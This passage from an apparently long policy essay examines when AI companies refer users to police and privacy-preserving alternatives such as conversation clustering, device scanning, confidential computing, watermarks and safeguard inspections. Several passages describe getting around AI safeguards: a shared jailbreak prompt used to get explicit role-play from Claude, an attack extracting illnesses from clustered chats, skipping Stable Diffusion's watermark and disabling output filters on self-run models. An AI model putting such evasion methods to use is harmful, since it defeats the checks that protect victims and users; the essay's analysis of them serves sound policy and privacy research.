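| The harm is imminent | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limited referrals to this |
| An identifiable person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive | No company required it |
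| A person decides, on facts in the conversation, using factors published in advance | Required | Only OpenAI said that people decide; no company published the deciding facts |
| The police receive only risks to others, not self-harm | Recommended | Only OpenAI said this |
| The company names the types of information it sends, and sends only what is necessary | Required | Only Microsoft said it limits the amount |
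| The state separately controls use of the conversation to punish the user | Recommended | Not assessed, because it is up to the state |
| Users know the procedure in advance and learn of a referral once the risk is over | Required in advance, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI described its procedure and general test; no company promised to tell users afterwards |

An attack must normally be imminent to justify a referral, but a strict rule would miss someone who has described buying a gun and scouting a building but has not chosen a day. The researchers would allow a referral in that case if the preparations are concrete and a person has confirmed that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. Whether the Tumbler Ridge account would have qualified depends on what was in the conversations.

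OpenAI does well in the table mainly because of one document, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). According to the document, software flags conversations, trained staff read them in context, and a smaller number go to a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria". If the conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. OpenAI does not publish the structured criteria, so users can't learn which facts make a risk credible.

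OpenAI's privacy policy, updated five months later, is much broader. It lets the company share personal data with governments for purposes that include protecting its rights and property. Neither document states which one prevails. The researchers at first treated the privacy policy as the real limit, but later gave priority to the document that deals specifically with referrals. If the privacy policy prevails, no company restricts referrals to threats to life or to imminent dangers.

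The other companies give themselves more freedom to report users. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to a person or to property, and its terms reserve a right to report users at its "sole discretion". It mentions imminent physical harm in a separate policy on government requests, and Dellinger suggests that this explains the Florida referral. But no government had made a request, so the woman could not have known from these documents which standard applied to her messages. xAI and Google do not name the police as a recipient in the provisions that would allow a referral.

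#### How far to trust the findings

The study starts from the principle that a company should use a conversation only to answer the user and must justify any other use. The researchers acknowledge that this is a choice of values, not a finding about what users expect. Someone who started from the safety of possible victims could ask companies to justify each decision not to call the police, and might well rank the criteria differently. The finding that companies don't disclose which facts decide whether they call the police would still hold. It is a problem on either view, because possible victims have as much reason as users to want to know what leads to a call.

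Three of the researchers who wrote the study also did the coding. They made 48 judgments each and all agreed on 41. Because they followed the same guidelines, their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines were right. The study also examined what companies publish, which may differ from what reviewers do. A company could make careful decisions despite having vague policies, or ignore a precise policy.

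### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to the authorities between July and September, a little over two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests in the entire first half of the year. The periods differ, but OpenAI now seems to report more emergencies to the police than it receives from them.

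Few of these referrals become public. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware story that describes the Florida conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach the police since August, but OpenAI alone had made many times that number of referrals.

OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but the total isn't evidence of that, because it would be the same whether 150 of the people had been planning an attack or only five. OpenAI did not say how many conversations its software had flagged or how many its reviewers had read and dismissed, so outsiders can't tell how selective it was. It also did not say how many referrals were false alarms, or how many led to an arrest, a conviction, medical help or nothing. Rijo adds that OpenAI gave no figures for earlier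 quarters and did not name the countries or agencies involved.

Counting arrests is less useful than it seems. The charge in Florida is for the messages themselves, so an arrest there confirms that she wrote them but gives little evidence of whether she would have attacked anyone. If the police visit someone and no violence follows, they may have prevented it, or there may have been none to prevent. It would be more useful to count how often the police found evidence outside the conversation, such as a weapon or a written plan.

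#### The farmer in Brazil

OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The Brazilian case involved a man whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

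The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have led to a man being detained for nearly two months over things he would never have done. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. Going by those dates, his detention began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the quarter whose total the case was supposed to illustrate.

The lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the company sent less personal information, which privacy advocates generally want, but it may have left out what a court needs to tell a plan from a role-play. "Only what is necessary" should therefore include enough of the conversation to be fair to the user.

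#### What single cases leave out

The cases that reach the news are a poor guide to how often companies make the wrong decision about reporting a user to the police. When a company fails to report someone who later carries out an attack, the case becomes known because of the attack. People who are reported needlessly may never find out, because no company promises to tell them, and those the police visit have good reasons to keep it quiet. Public cases therefore tend to make referral look too rare, regardless of whether it is.

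To work out how often its reviewers miss a real attacker, OpenAI would have to find out what happened to everyone whose conversations they read but did not refer to the police. Tumbler Ridge is one such failure, but it doesn't show how many similar decisions were right. OpenAI plans to publish safety reports every six months, with the first due in early 2027. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing error rates.

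### Responses short of calling the police

OpenAI and Anthropic each detected the conversation and had a person read it, so better scanning would not have changed either decision. The companies still had to judge what the words meant and whom, if anyone, to tell.

AI companies also have milder options than calling the police. OpenAI is introducing a feature that lets ChatGPT end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and it may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Adult users can also name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. A person reviews each alert before it is sent, and the contact does not receive the conversation. Cheon and colleagues favour measures like these, along with warnings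 and directions to counselling, for most cases that fall short of an imminent threat. Such measures harm an innocent user much less than a police visit would, but they do little to stop someone who has already decided to attack.

The same choice arises when a provider finds that a man has made a fake sexual image of his colleague. Nobody's life is in danger, so the American emergency exception would not ordinarily apply and a referral would fail the first of the eight criteria. Several companies' broader policies would still seem to let them report him. He may have committed a crime under English law, but the image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so routinely reporting such images would also send the police to couples and adult performers. If the provider is wrong, refusing the request or closing the account does less harm than a police report.

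Those responses leave the colleague unaware that the picture exists. The duty in *Tarasoff* was owed to the person in danger, so she might seem entitled to a warning too. But the provider usually has only her face and would have to identify her from a photograph to warn her. Many women would find that nearly as alarming as the fake picture.

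## Alternatives to reading users' private conversations

When a provider's staff read a private conversation, they have to decide what to do about the user, who has usually done nothing wrong. A provider can learn about misuse, and prevent some of it, without reading private conversations. Governments can also pressure the companies that an AI tool relies on, such as those that host a nudification site or process its payments. Few of these methods would identify a man who made one fake nude of his colleague, but several could make it harder for him to get one.

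### Grouping conversations by subject

Anthropic developed a system called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to learn what people use Claude for without having staff read their chats. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and short description for each remaining group, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. Staff might learn, without seeing any of the games, that many users ask Claude to run a fantasy role-playing game.

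The researchers tested the system on 19,476 artificial chats whose subjects they already knew. It reconstructed the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. When they ran it on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which a large company could easily afford.

Grouping similar conversations works best against misuse that involves many accounts. Anthropic found a large group of conversations in which different accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play from Claude, and it investigated and removed the accounts. The groups also revealed weaknesses in the company's classifiers. In a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, the classifiers had flagged only 60% of the conversations. They had also wrongly flagged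 people who wanted help with a job application.

The system would not detect one man with one picture. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding rare behaviour, and the minimum group size that protects innocent users would also protect him.

Anthropic removes much of that protection when it uses the system to look for abuse. It drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. For enforcement, grouping mainly gives staff a better way to choose which conversations to read. Anthropic states on a help page that the system gives employees no access to raw conversations, but that can only be true of its use for research.

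#### Counts that nobody can check

The method could be more valuable for measuring private misuse. xAI told Canada's privacy commissioner that it had no reliable way to break down the harmful deepfakes people had made with standalone Grok. A system like Clio, adapted to images, could estimate how many requests involve sexually editing an uploaded photo, but not how many of the people pictured had agreed to the edit.

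In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research teams use its system, each on about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions and received only categories and percentages. Anthropic found that badly worded questions could produce misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems, and that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question requires one.

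A regulator who asks what is sexual about each photo request could get an alarming total that includes many requests about ordinary beach holiday photos. The question needs a "nothing" option, and someone should first test it on chats that people can read. Anthropic had its partners test their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude.

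#### Whether the groups can leak

Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. In two weeks they identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. The test covered only attackers working from published material. Anthropic had considered attackers who plant their own conversations in the sample, but judged this too difficult to be a serious risk.

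In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried that kind of attack on a local copy of the system, using invented medical chats mixed with real public ones. An attacker who knew someone's age, gender and one symptom could extract the person's illness in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong when they thought they had identified it. The automatic privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

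This doesn't mean an attacker could expose 65% of Claude's users, because he would have to get his conversations into the same sample as his target's, and a sample of 250,000 from a service as busy as Claude will usually miss both. The attack also succeeded against fewer chats when the researchers analysed larger collections. But users' privacy depends on the attack being impractical, and Annamalai and colleagues point out that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details in advance. They favour formal guarantees, which mathematically limit how much the published results can reveal about any one person.

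### Scanning on the user's device

Client-side scanning checks content on the user's phone or computer instead of on a company's server. Its supporters mainly want it for encrypted messaging, where the server never has a readable copy. It is also attractive for AI images, because a picture made with an open-weight model may never reach a server.

Software that looks for known abuse images computes a fingerprint of each picture, called a hash, and compares it with a list of those images' hashes. A suitable hash changes little when someone resizes the picture. This method reveals almost nothing about people whose pictures don't match the list. But a newly generated picture isn't on any list, so the software can't find it until somebody has reported it.

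Finding new pictures requires a classifier that checks every photo on the device. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one innocent photo in 10,000, and the average phone holds 5,000 photos. Across 10 million phones, it would flag about 5 million innocent photos, probably including many of users' own children and partners. It also could not determine whether adults in the photos had consented.

Apple announced the best-known plan for client-side scanning in August 2021. iPhones would have compared photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, Apple's online storage. The system would not have detected newly generated images, because they would not have been on the list. Apple would have learned nothing about an account's photos until about 30 of them matched, and an employee would then have checked the matches. Within weeks, outsiders had extracted the hashing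 software from Apple's devices and produced different pictures with the same hash. Apple shelved the plan in 2022 after widespread criticism (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson and 13 other computer scientists and security experts argued against scanning users' devices at all. A scanner on a phone could examine everything stored there, so only the company's policy would limit it to photos being uploaded to the cloud. A government could demand that the company add other forbidden material to the list, and users could not check a secret list. Offenders could also study the software on their own phones and learn to evade it.

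The argument about evasion is weaker than it sounds, because many offenders are careless and companies already catch large numbers of them sharing known images. The argument about scope is stronger, especially for AI-made pictures, because a company that has put a classifier on users' phones can retrain it to recognise something else without first collecting a list of forbidden images.

A scanner would also miss many people who run open-weight models at home. Apple controls the software on an iPhone, but people who build their own computers can choose an operating system without a scanner.

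#### What British and European rules allow

The UK has not required scanning on devices. In November 2026, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stricter rules, which still need Parliament's approval. Martin reports that Ofcom said it had no power to regulate devices, and that large platforms would have to look for previously unseen abuse images only in content users share publicly. More sites, including pornography services, will have to look for known images, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. Under a separate power, Ofcom could order a company to search private messages with accredited software, but by mid-November it had not announced any accredited tools.

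In 2022 the European Commission proposed rules on searching messages, including encrypted ones, for child sexual abuse material. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content. This exclusion removes the main reason to scan on devices. Negotiators still disagree about unencrypted messages. National governments want to let companies scan all users voluntarily, while the European Parliament wants to require companies to scan suspects, according to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026).

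A sixth round of talks ended without agreement on this, and negotiators scheduled another for 8 December (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). They had also not settled whether voluntary scanning could cover new images as well as known ones. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* by Breyer (2026), a prominent opponent of the plan.

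There are no permanent rules yet, but a temporary regulation allows companies to scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028. It covers messages between people, so it could apply when someone sends an illegal picture to a friend but not when they make the picture with a standalone chatbot.

### Services that keep the provider out

Some engineers are working on AI services whose provider can't read what users type. Ordinary encryption protects a message on its way to the server, but the server normally has to decrypt it before a model can answer. Some services that advertise encryption protect only the stored history, so their servers still handle readable text when producing an answer.

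Confidential computing closes most of that gap. The model runs in a sealed part of the hardware that even the machine's operator can't normally inspect. The hardware also issues a signed statement of which software is running there, which the user's app can check before sending anything.

Apple has offered similar protection for some of its AI features since 2024. Ansari examined documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon dated May 2026 and found that Google rented out suitable machines, but that none of the four offered sealed processing through the ordinary interfaces to their models. The technology already exists, and Ansari attributes the delay to the companies' product decisions.

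Confidential computing would give innocent users better privacy than any other method here. A hacker who broke into the provider's storage would find no readable chats, and neither a newspaper's lawyers nor a curious employee could get them from the company. Police with a warrant couldn't get them either, nor could a reviewer trying to work out whether someone was planning a shooting.

A sealed service can still run a classifier that refuses prohibited requests without anyone at the company learning about them. But the provider can no longer review an account or notice that the classifier keeps making the same mistake. It could recover some of this ability by having the service report a single number for each account, such as how many requests the classifier had refused. A reviewer still couldn't read the conversations to clear a crime novelist whose work kept triggering refusals.

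### Marks of origin

Some AI tools mark the pictures they make. The mark can be a signed note attached to the file, as in the Content Credentials standard, or a pattern in the pixels that people can't see but software can detect. A screenshot removes the note. The pattern often survives cropping and compression, but someone trying to destroy it may succeed.

Neither kind of mark has any effect while the picture stays on the man's computer. If he sends it to friends and a copy reaches his colleague, the mark can help her show it is fake. The police may also be able to use the mark to identify which company to ask for records, if the company still has them. The mark does little to reduce her humiliation, since everyone in the office may already know the picture is fake.

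A provider could add a code that identifies the user's account. That would lead investigators to the man faster, but it would also let the company, and anyone who could compel or bribe it, trace an anonymous political cartoon. A mark that identifies only the tool reveals much less about innocent users.

Watermarks are least dependable for open-weight models. The original public code for Stable Diffusion added an invisible watermark in a separate step, which users could skip by deleting a line of code. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a picture is real.

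Hashing may help the colleague more if she has a copy of the fake. StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, computes a hash of the picture on her device and sends only the hash to participating platforms, which can block matching uploads. But she has to know the picture exists and obtain a copy, and the service can't remove it from the man's computer or from a forum that doesn't take part.

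### Pressure on suppliers

Governments and campaigners can try to cut nudification tools off from the businesses they rely on. App stores can remove apps but not websites. A hosting company can take a website offline until its owner finds another host, and a search engine or advertising network can make the site harder for new customers to find. In the UK, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising firms to stop serving a site that breaks the Online Safety Act, or to order internet providers to block it. Users can often get around a block with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country.

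Payment firms can cut off a site's income, but they have less control over what a new visitor can make. Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the first few pictures are free and require only an email address.

None of these companies needs to know what any customer made, but innocent people may lose a lawful service if, for example, a nervous payment firm drops all adult sites.

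Enforcement can target the companies that nudification sites rely on. In July 2025 Indicator found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 nudification sites it examined. Lawsuits can also close sites. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular sites in August 2024, and within a year ten were offline or no longer accessible in California. The leading sites still drew millions of visits a month afterwards.

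#### Activity after a large site closed

The best measurements concern forums where people share sexual fakes, not the tools that make them. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. A week later the forum Mr. Deepfakes closed, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened on three other sites: 4chan and two it does not name.

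To estimate how much activity there would have been without the two events, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a forecast for each section with sexual fakes. Each forecast closely followed its section's activity before 28 April, and they compared it with what people posted over the next 23 weeks. As a check, they repeated the calculation for the other sections, which the events should not have affected. A rank of 1 means the section with fakes departed from its forecast more than any of the others, relative to how closely each forecast had fitted before 28 April.

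| Section | Average weekly difference from forecast | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more posts | 1 of 10 |
| Site A, deepfakes | 737 more posts | 1 of 27 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | 103 more posts | 1 of 51 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | 17 more posts | 23 of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | 65 fewer posts | 8 of 48 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity elsewhere. People also kept asking strangers to make pictures for them. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board, 86% asked for a sexual fake, often of a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate.

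The evidence that the two events caused the increases is weaker. Activity on Site A began to rise in March, before the vote, and 4chan had been offline for much of late April. AI image tools were also improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased posts in a section for AI-made pictures but not in the ordinary pornographic sections used for the forecast. On Site B, only the "AI-generated" section clearly grew, and it can include pictures of people who don't exist.

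The study also ended in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to comply with the Act's 48-hour removal rule, and the researchers saw no sign that the sites were taking pictures down. The results therefore show that passing the Act and losing one large forum did not suppress sharing, but the study could not test the effect of an enforced removal rule.

Earlier closures had similar results. Mr. Deepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. That same year, two large American sex advertising sites shut after Congress passed laws against them. Within months, advertising and visits had grown on foreign sites, according to research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite. Their review also found that sites adapt to financial pressure. Some moved to fringe advertising networks, and the model-sharing site Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after its payment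 processor withdrew.

These findings give reason to doubt that closing one site reduces the total for long. They are less informative about the man who wants a picture for himself. He may give up if the first site he tries is gone and the second looks like a scam, but counts of forum posts would not include him either way. I take that possibility seriously, but nobody has measured it.

### Inspecting the safeguards

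A regulator can check how well a service prevents forbidden images without looking at anything its customers made. Inspectors test the service from their own accounts, then ask the company for records showing which filters were running, how strict they were, how often they failed in internal tests, and what the company changed afterwards. A dated log of changes might have shown, for example, whether xAI altered Grok between Reuters' two rounds of tests.

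Inspectors would have to look beyond the company that developed the model, because two apps that use the same model can have quite different safeguards. Ansari notes that Google lets business customers adjust its filter for sexually explicit material, but not its filter for CSAM. OpenAI offers a free moderation tool, but app developers have to build it into their products.

Fontana and colleagues call for independent audits and for safeguards that consider a whole conversation, because Grok's users often reached a sexual image through small edits. An inspector could make a similar series of edits to a consenting adult's photo and compare the last picture with the first.

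The company's own test results are useful but easy to manipulate. Ansari points out that such reports are neither independent nor tamper-evident, so a company could test a stricter model than the one it sells. Confidential computing could help because an inspector could use the hardware's signed statement to check which model and filter were in use.

Inspection protects users' privacy well, and it works the same way whether they publish their pictures or keep them. It can't identify an offender or show how many forbidden pictures a service has made. It also requires staff and a company that responds to inquiries. Köver reports that Germany's network regulator received more than 40 new posts for its work enforcing the AI Act, which covers much more than nudification tools. An anonymous site owner abroad may ignore the regulator.

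### Uncooperative companies and home computers

Ansari's survey of 20 methods gives a rough idea of how quickly controls weaken as opponents become more capable. Fifteen of the methods already have a commercial basis, but even these can fail against someone trying to defeat them. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 as adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable one, three against a highly capable one, and none against a state that runs models on its own computers. These are mostly one researcher's judgments. A second person independently rated how ready seven of the methods were for use and agreed exactly on five.

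Ansari considers output filters inadequate against even a moderately capable operator, who can run the model himself and turn them off. The owner of a nudification site can do this, so a regulator has to work through his web host, his payment firm or the courts. If he rents computing power, the cloud company can at least be required to identify him and cut him off, which it can do without examining the pictures.

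When the man runs an open-weight model at home, there is no company to inspect and no shared system to monitor. Ansari suggests controlling the chips instead. That may be practical for models that need a warehouse full of specialised processors, but an image generator can run on a gaming graphics card. Stopping him this way would mean monitoring a vast number of home computers, which is much more intrusive than having a chatbot provider check its own service.

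Governments can still act before someone obtains a model and after they share a picture made with it. Model-sharing sites can remove versions tuned to make sexual fakes, though that mainly stops casual users. Köver explains that the EU's rules also treat someone who strips the safeguards from an open model as the developer of a new system, so that person can be liable instead of the original developer. When an altered model appears online, regulators can pursue that person if they can find out who uploaded it.

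When someone has already downloaded a model, the remaining option is an ordinary police investigation. The police need some grounds to suspect that person, but they don't have to search the computers of people they don't suspect.
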